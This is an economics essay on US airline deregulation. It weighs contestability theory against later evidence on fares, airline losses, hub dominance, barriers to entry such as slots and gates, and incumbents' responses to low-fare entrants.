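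Airlines' early behavior supported this view. Between July 1978 and July 1979, the trunk and local service airlines added 449 nonstop routes and dropped 332. Of the new routes, 270 connected two airports where the airline already had a presence, and only nine connected two where it had none. If most of the competitive threat on an overpriced route comes from established airlines with staff and gates at either end, passengers could still be protected after most of the startups had gone.

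Bailey and Panzar acknowledged that airports were a weak point. Airlines often held long leases on gates and could decide whether to sublet them to a competitor. Laker Airways, a British low-fare airline, could not get space at New York's Kennedy airport although National had unused space in its terminal, so it sold tickets on Queens Boulevard and took its passengers to the airport by bus.

The assumption that incumbents respond slowly was weaker still. An airline needs time to plan and advertise a new route, while an incumbent can change a fare almost immediately. By the early 1990s US airlines were making roughly 80,000 fare changes a day, according to Bailey's *Confronting the Paradoxes* (1992). Aircraft are easy to move, but that isn't enough for hit-and-run entry if the incumbent matches the newcomer's fare before the new service begins.

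In his address, Baumol described perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely, if ever, reach it. Whether airline markets came close enough for the threat of entry to replace actual competition was an empirical question.

### Does the threat of entry hold fares down?

If airline routes were perfectly contestable, fares relative to cost would be no higher on a route with one airline than on a route with three. A new airline's arrival would not lower fares, because the possibility of its arrival would already have lowered them.

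Bailey and Panzar ran an early test of this view using a difference in fare limits. Around the start of 1980, local service airlines could charge 130 percent of the CAB's standard fare, while trunk carriers could generally charge only about 105 percent. If a local service airline with a monopoly did not fear competition from the trunks, it should have charged more than the trunks' limit. On routes of 201 to 400 miles, these monopolists did so about three-quarters of the time. On routes of more than 600 miles, which the trunks could easily have entered with their large fleets suited to long routes, 85 percent of the monopolists priced around the trunks' limit.

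Daniel Kaplan of the CAB's staff found a similar result in a statistical analysis that Bailey and Panzar report. He compared local service airlines' fares on 43 routes, allowing for distance and the presence of rivals. On routes of up to 400 miles without a competitor, fares were about 20 percent above the standard level. A trunk competitor reduced them by about 16 percentage points. On longer routes, fares were already near the standard level, and a trunk competitor made almost no difference.

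This is reasonable but limited evidence that potential competition worked on some long routes. The standard fare was too low to cover costs on short flights, which explains part of the difference between short and long routes. Jets were also scarce at the time, so Bailey and Panzar could not tell directly whether fares equaled cost. They were also testing only whether the threat of entry by the big trunk airlines held down small airlines' fares. They conceded that the small airlines did not yet have enough aircraft to hold down fares on the trunks, which carried most of the traffic.

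*Efficiency and Competition in the Airline Industry* (Graham, Kaplan and Sibley, 1983) tested two predictions central to the case for deregulation. The data largely confirmed the first, that CAB regulation had led airlines to fly too many empty seats. The second was that potential competition would hold fares at cost even on highly concentrated routes. Fares from late 1980 and early 1981 showed that concentration did affect fares, which the strong form of the theory rules out. This finding did not come from opponents of the reform, since Kaplan co-wrote the paper. *On the Contestability of Airline Markets* (Bailey, Kaplan and Sibley, 1983) investigated whether access to airports and to connecting passengers might be keeping rivals out.

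Borenstein and Rose found that decades later, other things equal, fares were still higher on concentrated routes and at airports where one airline dominated. The 1986 mergers of TWA with Ozark in St. Louis and Northwest with Republic in Minneapolis suggest why the threat of entry works in some places and not in others. The Department of Transportation approved both deals, believing that potential entrants would restrain fares. Kleit (1991), in *Competition without Apology*, reports that fares rose in Minneapolis, where a newcomer could not get gates, but not in St. Louis, where gates were available and Southwest moved in. Kleit, a Federal Trade Commission economist, considered deregulation a great success but thought its original supporters had come close to treating airline markets as perfectly contestable. Two cities are a small sample, and in St. Louis it took actual entry, not just the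 threat of it, to restrain fares.

The Transportation Research Board tracked average inflation-adjusted fares at large current and former hubs from 1990 to mid-1998.

| City | Low-fare airlines | Change in real fares |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City | Morris Air, then Southwest | −40% |
| Atlanta | ValuJet, then AirTran | −33% |
| St. Louis | Southwest and others | −24% |
| Memphis | Southwest and others | −22% |
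| Charlotte and Pittsburgh | No lasting entry | Less than −5% |

These differences are large, but low-fare airlines choose where to fly, and they may have picked cities where fares were going to fall anyway, perhaps because traffic was growing. A better test would follow each route over time and separate the date when an entrant became a serious threat from the date when it started flying.

Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, did this with Southwest. The airline added 21 airports between 1993 and 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines*, which gave them many routes to study. When Southwest already serves airport A and opens at airport B, it has staff and gates at both ends, so it becomes much more likely to connect them. If other airlines cut their A–B fares before Southwest starts flying the route, they are responding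 to a threat, because Southwest has not yet taken any passengers on it.

Goolsbee and Syverson found that incumbents cut fares significantly when Southwest threatened to enter a route. More than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it began flying the route. Incumbents cut fares only on the threatened routes, not on flights from nearby competing airports that Southwest did not serve, so a general fall in costs or demand is an unlikely explanation. The evidence was mixed on whether the incumbents were trying to keep Southwest out or preparing for its entry.

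Potential competition clearly matters, since incumbents cut fares before Southwest flew the route. But in a perfectly contestable market, Southwest's arrival at airport B would have changed nothing, because the threat of entry by other airlines would already have pushed fares down to cost. Fares also fell further when Southwest started flying the route. Southwest was an unusual potential entrant, a well-run airline with low costs and a base at both ends of the route. A newly founded airline, or a high-cost rival with no gates, may not have the same effect.

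A weaker version of this view is still defensible. The number of airlines on a route is an incomplete measure of competition, because a nearby rival can hold fares down without flying the route. But a potential competitor usually protects passengers less than an actual one does, and it may not protect them at all where it cannot get a gate.

### How much did passengers gain?

Average fares fell about as fast in the decade before deregulation as in the decade after it, though supporters often cite the substantial fall after 1978 as proof that deregulation worked. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the average inflation-adjusted price of flying one mile fell by 2.1 percent a year from 1968 to 1978 and by 2.0 percent a year from 1978 to 1988. Traffic also grew faster in the earlier decade, at 7.6 percent a year compared with 6.1 percent. The CAB had begun to allow discounts in 1976, so the last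 part of the earlier decade was not fully regulated, but that period is too short to explain the whole trend.

To measure the effect of deregulation, we need to know what fares would have been without it. One way to estimate them is with the fare formula that the CAB adopted in the 1970s, which the Department of Transportation has kept updating for changes in costs and productivity. In 2011, actual fares were about 26 percent below those given by the formula. Borenstein and Rose estimate that this difference would be worth about $31 billion to passengers that year, but they explain why the figure may be far too high.

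The formula is based on airlines filling 55 percent of their seats, but by 2011 they were filling 83 percent. If about 80 percent of a flight's cost doesn't depend on the number of passengers, carrying 51 percent more of them lowers the cost per passenger by about 27 percent. A regulator who accounted for this would have set fares slightly below the actual ones. The formula also gives the full coach fare, but by one estimate discounts had already lowered average coach fares by about 15 percent in 1977. The table applies each correction separately to a trip with a formula fare of $100.

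| Assumption about regulation | Regulated fare | Actual fare | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the formula fare | $100 | $74 | 26% |
| Discounts continue as in 1977 | $85 | $74 | 13% |
| Formula adjusted for fuller aircraft | $73 | $74 | None |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about deregulation because it is calculated as if regulated airlines would also have filled 83 percent of their seats, even though they tended to compete by adding flights. Graham and colleagues' results support the view that regulation caused much of the waste from empty seats. If deregulation filled the planes, the savings count as a benefit of deregulation, although some of them came at the expense of passengers' comfort.

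Another correction would increase the estimated gain. The formula assumes that the industry's productivity growth would have happened anyway. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston argued that deregulation had caused some of it, so they raised the hypothetical regulated fare by 8.7 percent for the years after 1983. But a reformed CAB might have encouraged productivity too, and nobody can observe how it would have behaved over thirty years. Deregulation probably lowered average fares, but possibly by much less than the usual estimate of 26 percent.

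Lower fares were only part of what passengers gained. Bailey's 1992 article reproduces Winston's estimates, in billions of 1990 dollars. Lower fares were worth $6.5 billion, but restrictions such as a required Saturday-night stay cost passengers $3 billion. More frequent flights were worth $8.5 billion, less $1 billion for longer travel times. More than two-thirds of the net gain therefore came from better schedules. Economists had predicted almost no net benefit from flight frequency because they had not foreseen how far airlines would reorganize around hubs. Deregulation may have helped passengers mainly by letting airlines redesign their networks, a different mechanism from the one in contestability theory.

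After deregulation, fares fell more on long routes than on short ones, and in 2011 nearly a third of economy passengers still paid more than the formula fare. The Transportation Research Board found that, between 1992 and 1997, real fares fell on the busiest routes regardless of the number of competitors, but rose on quieter ones. Southwest and most of the other low-fare airlines had entered only the busiest markets, so competition, whether actual or potential, gave passengers elsewhere less protection.

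### Are failed airlines a sign that competition works?

Bailey argued that "the failure of firms means that markets are working," in reply to critics who cite the many airline bankruptcies as evidence that deregulation failed. Competition is supposed to remove badly run companies, and the CAB had prevented this for forty years. Bailey blamed Braniff's collapse on reckless expansion, Pan Am's on a badly executed merger with National, and Eastern's on poor choices of aircraft and poor labor relations. In each case, other airlines kept flying and communities kept their service.

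Bailey also argued that the shakeout was normal. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that many firms enter a young industry while its basic design is unsettled, and that most disappear once a standard design emerges. The number of American car makers fell from eighty to fewer than twenty in the two decades after the closed steel body arrived in 1923. Bailey thought the airline equivalent of a standard design was the combination of hubs and computerized pricing.

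This reply is persuasive against the claim that bankruptcy in itself harms passengers. But it risks becoming circular, because bad management is easy to find at any company after it has failed. It also fits poorly with contestability theory, in which exit is costless and an airline that made a mistake moves its aircraft to another route, as airlines did hundreds of times in 1978 and 1979. Braniff's heavy losses look more like the result of unrecoverable costs, even allowing for the recession and the price of fuel.

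The reply would be wrong if competition were removing the more efficient airlines, and there is some evidence that it does. Borenstein and Rose compared operating costs per seat-mile and found that most low-cost entrants disappeared despite seemingly enormous cost advantages over the older airlines, a failure rate they call puzzling. People Express's defeat by American's pricing shows that efficiency involves more than low costs. But if low-cost airlines fail because they cannot get gates, or because an incumbent cuts its fares only until they leave, their failure does not show that passengers preferred something better.

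The most useful evidence is what happens to fares after an airline leaves the market, and Spirit's recent closure provides a test. If fares on its old routes stay near their previous level, after allowing for fuel and other costs, the remaining airlines and the threat of new ones are keeping fares down as Bailey expected. If fares rise and stay high for several years without attracting another low-cost airline, free entry is not protecting those passengers.

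## The view that airline competition destroys itself

An older school of critics sees airline failures as evidence that competition cannot last, whereas Bailey saw them as evidence that it was working. In the critics' view, airlines that compete freely cut fares until most of them lose money, and the survivors then merge. They call this destructive competition, and preventing it was one of the CAB's official duties.

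Borenstein and Rose quote a 1935 federal report that called it "a piece of folly" to let six airlines struggle where traffic could support only one good one. *The Financial Performance of the Airline Industry Post-Deregulation* (Dempsey 2008), which makes the critics' fullest case, reports that before regulation, investors had lost half the capital they put into US airlines. Congress expected that without controls, bankruptcies and mergers would leave an oligopoly or a monopoly.

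On this view, the CAB's entry limits preserved competition. *Written Testimony of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2025), given to a Senate subcommittee, reports that the four largest airlines' share of traffic fell from 82 percent in 1939 to 59 percent in 1972. The decline counts in the Board's favor, although most big routes still had only one or two airlines.

Kahn had listed three conditions for destructive competition in his textbook: fixed or sunk costs are a large share of total costs, the industry has long and recurring periods of excess capacity, and there are too many sellers for them to restrain themselves in their common interest. Prices can then stay near marginal cost, and below average cost, for years. In 1977 Kahn told Congress that this was unrealistic for airlines because a fairly small number of them would keep competing with each other on route after route. By 1988 he was calling the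 industry's profit record since deregulation "dismal" and saying that deregulation bore "substantial responsibility" for it.

### Why airlines sell seats below average cost

American could offer some seats at close to People Express's fares because an extra passenger adds very little to the cost of a scheduled flight. A seat left empty at departure earns nothing, so any fare above that small added cost is worth accepting. If every airline prices this way, fares can fall too low to pay for the aircraft and crews.

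Airlines also find it hard to cut capacity by small amounts. If demand between Omaha and St. Louis falls by 10 percent, an airline cannot make each aircraft 10 percent smaller. It can cancel flights, but business travelers, who pay the most, prefer the airline with the most departures, so it risks losing them to a rival. Each airline therefore has a reason to keep its flights even when all of them would earn more by cutting back together.

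Some spare seats are useful. Dempsey, a law professor, cites Boeing studies which found that when flights are 60 percent full on average, 7 percent of them have no room for late bookings. When the average is 70 percent, 21 percent of flights have no room.

These premises are sound for a flight leaving tomorrow, but they are weaker over a few months because an airline can ground aircraft and save the fuel. US airlines cut their schedules rapidly in the second half of 2008, after oil prices rose. Aircraft leases and labor agreements take longer to change.

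### The empty core

Some economists use game theory to give a more formal explanation for why airline markets might never settle down. An arrangement is in the "core" if no group of participants could do better by leaving it and making a deal among themselves. If every possible arrangement can be broken up in this way, the core is empty.

Suppose a 100-seat flight costs $10,000 however many people are on it, and 150 travelers will each pay up to $120. One airline can fill its aircraft at $120 and make a $2,000 profit, which attracts a rival. But two flights cost $20,000, and the 150 travelers together will pay at most $18,000, so at least one airline must lose money. When one leaves, the other becomes profitable again and attracts another rival.

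In a contestable market, the first airline could prevent this by charging only $100, its average cost, but that doesn't work here because 50 travelers are still without a seat. A rival could charge those 50 travelers $110 and win 50 of the first airline's passengers with a $99 fare. It would collect $10,450 and make a profit, while the first airline flew half empty. The first airline could then do the same to the rival.

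No other set of fares solves the problem. Any 100 travelers could hire an idle aircraft for $10,000 and get a flight worth $12,000 to them, so a stable arrangement must leave every group of 100 at least $2,000 better off. That requires an average gain of at least $20 per traveler, or $3,000 across all 150, but the largest total gain the route can produce is $2,000, from one full flight.

Fares are unstable in this example because 150 travelers can't exactly fill aircraft with 100 seats each. A fare of $100 would be stable with exactly 100 or 200 travelers. It would also be stable if the second aircraft had 50 seats and cost $5,000 to fly, but smaller aircraft usually cost more per seat.

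The mismatch matters much less on a busy route. If 1,050 people want to travel, eleven flights can cover their total cost of $110,000 at a fare of about $105. An airline could still gain by cutting its fare slightly to fill its own aircraft, leaving the empty seats to other airlines, but a little customer loyalty might prevent that. The empty core should therefore cause the most trouble on routes with few flights. However, Dempsey finds some of the most ruinous pricing on long trips such as Seattle to Philadelphia, where several airlines compete to carry passengers through their hubs.

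*Market instability* (Button, 2017) argues that the airlines' swings between profit and loss are partly a sign of an empty core. It accepts that shifts in demand and fuel prices also played a role, and that deregulation brought net social gains. But recessions and fuel shocks would produce similar swings even in a market with a stable arrangement. The theory also explains turnover better than it explains decades of losses, since investors who expected to lose money would eventually stop buying aircraft.

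### Forty years of profits and losses

The losses are well established. Borenstein (2011), in *Why Can't US Airlines Make Money?*, puts them at nearly $60 billion on domestic flights since deregulation, in 2009 dollars. The longer version, *On the Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines*, counts losses in 23 of the 31 years from 1979 to 2009. The table combines the longer version's totals with simple averages of the yearly profit margins that Dempsey lists, which include international flights.

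| Period | Average net profit margin (Dempsey) | Domestic profit or loss in 2009 dollars (Borenstein) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1977 | About 2.3% | Not covered |
| 1979–1989 | Under 0.5% | $10 billion loss |
| 1990–1999 | Under 0.5% | $5 billion profit |
| 2000–2009 | About −5% (to 2005) | $54 billion loss |

Airlines earned more under regulation than after it, but still less than manufacturers, which typically earned 4 to 6 percent over the long run. The table shows that nearly all of the net loss after 1978 came in one decade, which began with the September 11 attacks and ended in a financial crisis.

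Defenders of deregulation blame the industry's losses on fuel, recessions, taxes and old labor contracts. Dempsey's best answer is a comparison with the 1970s. The price of jet fuel rose by 89 percent in 1974, during a recession and just after the airlines had bought fleets of wide-body jets, yet the industry made a profit of about 2 percent that year. In 1990 the price rose by only 29 percent, and the industry lost about 5 percent. The airlines did better in 1974 because the CAB let them raise fares to cover their fuel and agree with one another to limit flights, and protected their routes from new competition. Regulation protected the airlines from the shock, but largely by passing the cost to their passengers.

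Borenstein tested the common explanations for the airlines' losses. Taxes rose as a share of the ticket price mainly because fares fell. In dollars, the average tax per ticket in 2009 was about the same as in the late 1990s, when the airlines were profitable. Fuel was fairly cheap from 1986 to 2004, but the industry lost money in 13 of those 19 years. Demand more than doubled between 1979 and 2000, yet the airlines lost $3 billion over that period. The explanations are more convincing after 2000. Demand fell by about 20 percent in two years, and by 2009 fares were 20 percent lower than in 2000 even though fuel cost about 50 percent more.

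The older airlines' high costs were the other main cause. For most of the period, these airlines spent 30 to 60 percent more than low-cost airlines to fly a seat the same distance. They could once charge much higher fares too, but their fare premium shrank by more than 60 percent over twenty years. Old labor contracts partly explain the higher costs, perhaps less through wages than through rules about who may do which job. Southwest paid its pilots and flight attendants about as much as its older rivals did.

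The low-cost carriers' record is difficult for the critics to explain. If competition were ruinous for any airline, these carriers should have done as badly as other airlines, but they lost much less after 2000 and kept growing. Dempsey replies that if every airline had Southwest's costs, they would still compete away their profits, and that by 2005 even Southwest was profitable only because it had locked in low fuel prices. Borenstein found that excluding Southwest's fuel gains from 2006 to 2009 narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it.

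Airlines filled 71 percent of their seats in 2000 and 81 percent in 2009, during their worst decade. The excess capacity that critics describe was by then mainly seats that airlines could fill only at fares below cost, rather than empty seats.

Those seats came mainly from older airlines and their regional partners, not from new airlines. Borenstein found that the older airlines' and partners' fleets accounted for most of the changes in capacity, and that the low-cost airlines' fleets were no more erratic. The largest pilots' union believed that new airlines overexpanded and drove down everyone's fares, so it wanted the government to require them to have more capital before licensing them.

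The industry was close to breaking even in 2010, and its finances then improved. *Airline Consolidation, Merger Retrospectives, and Oil Price Pass-Through* (Steinbaum, 2018) describes how the mergers that reduced six older airlines to three led to an "era of high profits," helped by separate charges for bags and legroom. Flights were still perishable and aircraft still indivisible, so those features alone cannot make losses inevitable. But the recovery fits Kahn's third condition, because a few large airlines can restrain themselves more easily than many small ones.

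The profits of the 2010s raise a problem for the empty-core argument, which says that a profitable airline will attract a rival. William McGee, a critic of deregulation, wrote in ProMarket that no new airline entered between 2007 and 2021. Existing low-cost airlines did expand, so competition continued, but there was no quick entry like that in the worked example. Either something kept new companies out, or they expected the profits to disappear once they entered.

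The pandemic then brought another federal rescue. Results have been uneven since, as Spirit's closure and the troubles at JetBlue and Frontier show.

### Do bankrupt airlines pull down everyone's fares?

An airline in Chapter 11 keeps flying while it reduces its debts and labor costs, so bankruptcy doesn't remove surplus flights as it should. The airline can then afford lower fares than a healthy rival that pays its bills in full, and it may cut fares sharply to raise cash. By 2005 more than half of US airline capacity belonged to companies in Chapter 11. Dempsey argues that the bankruptcy laws therefore prolong the excess capacity that causes the failures.

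In the early 1990s, executives at American, United and Delta asked the Department of Transportation to revoke bankrupt airlines' certificates, arguing that these airlines no longer met the financial fitness test. All three companies later went through Chapter 11 bankruptcy.

The evidence that bankrupt airlines hurt their rivals is weak. Morrison and Winston estimated in 1995 that other airlines gained $1.6 billion from these bankruptcies, because passengers avoided the bankrupt carriers and those carriers' competitors could charge more. Dempsey, who reports the estimate, dismisses it as extravagant but offers no figure of his own. He also had a stake in the industry as vice chairman of Frontier's parent company, which filed for Chapter 11 shortly after he wrote the article.

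One estimate isn't enough to settle the matter, and this one predates the much larger bankruptcies of the 2000s. Simple comparisons of fares before and after a filing are also inconclusive, because airlines tend to file during recessions, when fares are falling anyway. It is also unclear how much capacity would disappear if bankrupt airlines had to close, since, as Dempsey himself notes, a surviving airline can repaint a failed competitor's aircraft and fly them.

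### The proposal to treat airlines as public utilities

Two weeks after Spirit closed, Sitaraman argued in *How to Think About Spirit's Failure—and the Airline Crisis* (2026) that if airlines can survive only through constant mergers or government rescues, the industry is more like a public utility than a competitive market. In Senate testimony the previous year, he listed the traditional tools for regulating such industries, including a duty to serve, reasonable rates, equal treatment of customers, limits on owning related businesses and, when necessary, restrictions on entry.

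In the worked example, a regulator could give one airline the route and cap its fare at $100. The airline would cover its costs and the cycle would stop. But 50 people would still have no seat, and the regulator would have to know that the flight's true cost was $10,000. With no rivals, the airline would also have less reason to cut that cost to $8,000.

The CAB controlled entry and fares, but airlines still added too many flights, so in the early 1970s the Board approved agreements among them to reduce their schedules. A regulator that wants to stop wasteful competition may therefore also have to control the number of flights, which is a much bigger job than deciding who may enter.

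Parts of the utility approach don't depend on restricting entry. In *How to Fix Flying*, McGee and Sitaraman (2024) also want more competition at airports and would require airlines to have plans and funding for a crisis. Requiring reserves would address the rescues directly, but it would raise costs for new airlines as well as old ones.

Other economists propose nearly the opposite. Winston (2026), in *Let Carmakers and Airlines Be "Free to Compete"*, blames the airlines' fragility on government protection and would let foreign airlines fly domestic routes. Stout, in testimony to Congress in 2026, accepted that airlines have high fixed costs and low margins but blamed government limits on airport access and foreign ownership for entrenching the incumbents. Winston's view implies that foreign competition would produce stronger airlines, while the destructive-competition view implies that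 it would add seats to a market that already has too many. The ban on foreign airlines can't by itself explain the timing of the losses, because it also applied in profitable years.

### What the critics predicted

Sitaraman and Dempsey both collect forecasts from the 1970s. The reformers made some bad ones. Kennedy's subcommittee cited a prediction that the country could support as many as 200 efficient airlines, but McGee recently counted 12 scheduled passenger carriers. Opponents of deregulation predicted the industry's structure more accurately than they predicted fares or investment.

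| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Frank Lorenzo: "a couple of large airlines" would remain | Close. The four largest had 51% of traffic in 1977 and 68% in 2024–25 |
| Senator Barry Goldwater: more flights and lower fares at first, then bankruptcies and mergers | Correct |
| Goldwater: higher fares in the long run | Wrong on average through 2009, after inflation, but right on some routes |
| The airlines' trade association: airlines would abandon routes | Correct for some small cities |
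| Opponents generally: airlines would be unable to raise capital | Wrong for at least two decades |

Lorenzo's Texas Air helped make his forecast come true by buying Eastern and People Express. On small cities, Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia later apologized for voting for the 1978 Act, saying airlines had quickly left his state and fares there had soared.

Of the critics' failed forecasts, the one about capital damages their theory most. The US passenger fleet grew every year from 1979 to 2001, and its total seats more than doubled. Airlines borrowed to pay for much of this growth. At the large carriers Dempsey tracks, debt rose from an average of 45 percent of capitalization in 1978 to 74 percent in 1990, which left them less able to survive the next recession. Growth has been less clear since 2001. Sitaraman notes that airlines flew 807,000 domestic flights in December 2003 and 692,000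 in December 2024, though planes had become fuller.

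## The view that incumbents and weak merger control shut competition down

A third group of critics thinks Congress was right to free entry but did too little to protect the airlines that entered. Established carriers kept their hubs, loyal customers, booking systems and airport gates, and the government then let them merge. Several of these critics had helped bring about deregulation. Michael Levine's 1965 comparison of fares in California had supported the case for reform. He set out the critics' argument in 1987, after working at the CAB and running an airline. Borenstein measured the effect on fares, and Kahn came to blame the government for approving mergers between direct competitors.

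A young official who had come to Washington with Kahn later put everything into Air America, a low-fare airline that failed. The former official wrote in a retrospective in The American Prospect that four of the reformers' six main assumptions were completely false, including the assumptions that size did not matter and that barriers to entry were low.

### Why it is hard to compete with a hub

An airline that flies from a hub to 20 cities gains 21 new city pairs to sell when it adds another city, because passengers can change planes at the hub. A newcomer that flies the same new route but has no other flights at the hub can sell only one city pair.

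The connecting passengers also help pay for the flight. In a made-up example, 80 people a day fly from the new city to the hub, and four more connect to each of the other 20 cities, for another 80. The hub airline carries all 160 on two 100-seat flights that cost $8,000 each, or $100 per passenger. An entrant can operate the same aircraft for $6,000. If it runs one flight and wins half of the local passengers, it carries 40 people at a cost of $150 each. The hub airline still has 120 passengers, so its cost rises only to about $133 each, which is less than the entrant's even though the entrant's flight is a quarter cheaper to operate.

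The entrant can solve this problem if its low fares persuade more people to fly. With 80 passengers, its cost per person falls to $75. This is one reason low-fare airlines mostly chose busy routes.

Heavier traffic seems to produce only modest savings. Borenstein and Rose report that doubling the passengers on an unchanged network lowers average cost by roughly 15 percent, although the elasticity they cite, 0.85, implies a figure closer to 10 percent. Doubling the network along with the traffic saves almost nothing more. The hub airline's larger advantage may be that travelers prefer the carrier with the most flights and destinations. World Airways failed even though, according to The American Prospect, it could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for as much as 20 percent less than American or United.

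Hubs did not guarantee success either. Airlines raced to build them in the late 1980s, then abandoned several that lost money, including those in Nashville, Raleigh-Durham and Kansas City.

### Frequent flyers, travel agents and booking screens

American introduced the first frequent-flyer program at the start of the 1980s, and its rivals quickly copied it. These programs reward travelers more than proportionally for staying with one airline. If ten trips earn a free one, a traveler who has taken eight with the hub airline has a good reason to take the next two with it as well, even if a newcomer offers a lower fare. There is also a conflict of interest, because the employer often pays for the ticket while the traveler keeps the reward. Continental made this unusually plain in the late 1980s by handing $50 bills to passengers on expensive tickets.

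Large airlines rewarded travel agents in a similar way, paying them bonus commissions for sending them more business. Agents issued more than 80 percent of tickets until the late 1990s, and most searched for flights on computer reservation systems that airlines owned. The two leading systems, American's Sabre and United's Apollo, listed their owners' flights first. A competitor's more convenient flight might not appear until the tenth screen. Some new airlines also paid five or ten times the booking fees that established airlines paid. The CAB restricted biased displays in 1984, and the government tightened the rules in 1992.

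Kleit doubted that any of this kept out good competitors. A small airline could join a larger one's frequent-flyer program, and an employer could book travel centrally or keep the miles its employees earned. More than 30,000 travel agencies competed for customers who could easily check a fare elsewhere. Kleit compared the ordering of flights on a screen to the placement of brands on a grocery shelf. But American and United owned the reservation systems that displayed the flights, and new airlines had few other ways to reach customers.

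Cooper (1999), in *Freeing Public Policy from the Deregulation Debate*, cites estimates by Morrison and Winston that hubs raised fares by 5.4 percent, frequent-flyer programs by 7.9 percent and manipulation of reservation systems by 9.4 percent. Cooper, the research director of the Consumer Federation of America, adds these to get 22.7 percent. The total is less reliable than the separate estimates, because a frequent-flyer program is worth more to an airline with a hub and the effects may overlap.

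Online booking has since removed much of the advantage that reservation systems gave their owners. Yet almost no new airlines started between 2007 and 2021, so biased reservation displays can't explain the more recent lack of entry.

### Slots and gates

In 1985 the FAA made takeoff and landing slots at four crowded airports tradable, but it first gave most of the slots to the airlines already using them. A newcomer generally had to buy slots from a competitor. By the early 1990s a well-timed pair at Chicago O'Hare could cost $5 million or more, and a useful schedule needed several pairs.

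An established airline may rationally pay more for a slot than an entrant would, even if the airline has no good use for the slot. If the entrant would earn $3 million a year from the slot, but its lower fares would cost the incumbent $4 million, the incumbent gains by paying up to $4 million to keep the slot from the entrant. Regulators required airlines to use their slots or lose them, but at one stage an airline could keep a slot by using it only 55 percent of the time.

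Kleit replied that no single airline dominated any of the four airports and that each had a competing airport nearby. Kleit thought airlines hesitated to sell slots for cash because they had no clear legal title to the slots and feared Congress would criticize them for profiting from a gift.

Gates affected far more airports. Many had given the largest local airline 15- to 30-year leases on most of their gates, often signed before 1978, and some had also given it a veto over new construction. In return, the airlines backed the bonds that paid for terminals and took on much of the financial risk. Borenstein and Rose cite research by Snider and Williams, who found that competition increased at some airports after a change in financing reduced this preferential access. That is better evidence than complaints from failed airlines, because it shows what happened when the barrier was lowered.

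### Do passengers pay more at dominated hubs?

The Transportation Department estimated that in 1988 fares at the eight most concentrated hubs were about 19 percent above the national average. Those hubs handled about 4 percent of national traffic. Kleit reproduces the estimates, some of which appear below.

| Hub | Share of traffic | Fares relative to national average |
|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | One airline, 78% | +34.1% |
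| Memphis | One airline, 86% | +28.8% |
| Minneapolis | One airline, 78% | +19.7% |
| St. Louis | One airline, 82% | +17.8% |
| Pittsburgh | One airline, 86% | +10.4% |
| Atlanta | Two airlines, 93% | +40.2% |
| Dallas | Two airlines, 79% | +18.5% |
| Denver | Two airlines, 85% | −5.4% |

Fares did not always rise with concentration. Atlanta had two large airlines but higher fares than any city with only one. Among the one-airline hubs, Memphis had the biggest increase in concentration between 1984 and 1988, but its fare premium barely changed. Kleit suggested that passengers might be paying for better service, such as more staff and more convenient terminals, which the fare data did not record.

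The airlines said instead that fares were higher at hubs because those cities attracted business travelers, who want frequent flights and last-minute seats and cost more to serve. Borenstein and Rose answer that the difference in cost is too small to account for the difference in fares. They also criticize studies that measure the number of leisure travelers by counting discount tickets. An airport with few discounts will seem to have few leisure travelers, even if it has few discounts because its main airline doesn't need to offer them.

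The Transportation Research Board found that inflation-adjusted fares in Dayton, Nashville and Raleigh-Durham, which lost their hubs in the 1990s, fell by about 20 percent between 1990 and 1998. These cities presumably kept their business travelers, so the mix of passengers is unlikely to be the whole explanation for higher fares at hubs. But fares also fell at most of the other hubs, and a few of those with new low-fare airlines had equal or larger declines.

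A fare premium of around 20 percent is a reasonable estimate for the most dominated hubs in the late 1980s, but it does not measure how much worse off their passengers were, because a hub also gives its city many more nonstop flights than local demand would support. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the standard deviation of fare premiums across US airports fell from 24 percent in 1996 to 13 percent in 2011, as low-cost airlines expanded.

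### Matching fares and adding flights

In the mid-1990s three low-cost airlines, Vanguard, Western Pacific and Sunjet, began flying from American's hub at Dallas/Fort Worth. *United States of America v. AMR Corporation* (2003), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, describes how American responded on routes to Kansas City, Wichita, Colorado Springs and Long Beach. It matched the newcomers' fares, sold more seats at those fares, and added flights or used larger aircraft. Its own planning models had indicated that the extra capacity would lose money. Each newcomer left the route, failed to establish itself or closed. American then reduced flights and raised fares to about their earlier level, though it usually kept more capacity than before the newcomers arrived.

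American had offered only a limited number of cheap seats when it competed with People Express. The government argued that a limited response would have been cheaper here too, because American could have kept many of its business travelers with its better schedule and frequent-flyer program. The government said that flooding the route with cheap seats made sense only if this drove the competitor away. But the Transportation Research Board pointed out that business travelers might have accepted fewer flights in return for an unrestricted low fare, in which case the limited response might have failed.

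The Transportation Department started work on a policy against such tactics in the summer of 1997, according to GAO's *Aviation Competition* (1999), and published a draft in April 1998. It proposed to investigate a hub airline that responded to a new low-fare competitor in any of three ways:

- It added capacity and sold a large number of seats at very low fares.
- It carried more local passengers at the low fares than the newcomer had seats.
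- It carried more local passengers at the low fares than the newcomer did.

In each case, the hub airline's response also had to bring in less local revenue than a "reasonable alternative" would have. For example, if a newcomer offered 300 seats a day and the hub airline sold 400 seats at the same fare, the Department would ask whether a more limited response would have earned more. The draft treated these signs as grounds for an inquiry, not as proof of a violation.

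Critics objected that the Department would end up supervising fares again. Thierer (1998) argued in *20th Anniversary of Airline Deregulation* that policymakers were close to abandoning a successful experiment. Congress ordered a review, which the Transportation Research Board carried out. The Board's committee considered 32 complaints from new airlines. Half concerned fare cuts and extra capacity, ten mostly concerned access to airports, and six concerned marketing and other matters.

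The committee looked more closely at 12 cases of entry. In nine of them, at least one established airline cut its average fare by a third or more within two quarters. In four, the established airlines added at least a third more seats. Two years after entry, six of the newcomers had left the route, though one of them, ValuJet, had left for unrelated reasons. The other six were still competing, and in five of those cases fares on both sides were still much lower than before entry.

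In at least two of the five unexplained exits, the incumbent followed the pattern that worried the Department by cutting fares and adding seats, then raising fares soon after its rival left. These cases came from complaints and the Department's own suspicions, so they probably overstate how common such conduct was. It is also hard to recognize in time, because the cases in which passengers gained lasting lower fares looked much like those in which they did not early on.

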